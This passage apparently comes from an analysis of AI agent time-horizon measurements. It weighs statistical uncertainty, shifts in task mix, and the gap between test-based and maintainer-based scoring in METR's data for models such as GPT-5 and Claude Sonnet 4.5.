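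But the evidence is only one person's reading of one chart over six months. With a slope of 0.6, growth in the horizon from 15 to 34 minutes would raise an agent's success rate on 15-minute tasks from 80% to 89%. Faulty tasks or inconsistent scoring could hide a gain of that size. The comparison is also valid only if the mix of tasks stayed the same. If the tasks came from researchers' current work, and the researchers handed the easier parts to agents as the agents improved, the remaining tasks would get harder and the horizon could stay flat while ability rose.

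Having both tests and maintainers score the same work is a better way to tell a constant penalty from a growing one, because the models, tasks and human times are identical under both standards. But METR's data cover too few models and too narrow a range of task lengths to show which it is. If the gap between the two horizons doubled every year, the maintainers' horizon would fall only 1.3 doublings further behind over the 15 months of the study. The maintainers' horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by more than that, two doublings, though the models came out less than two months apart.
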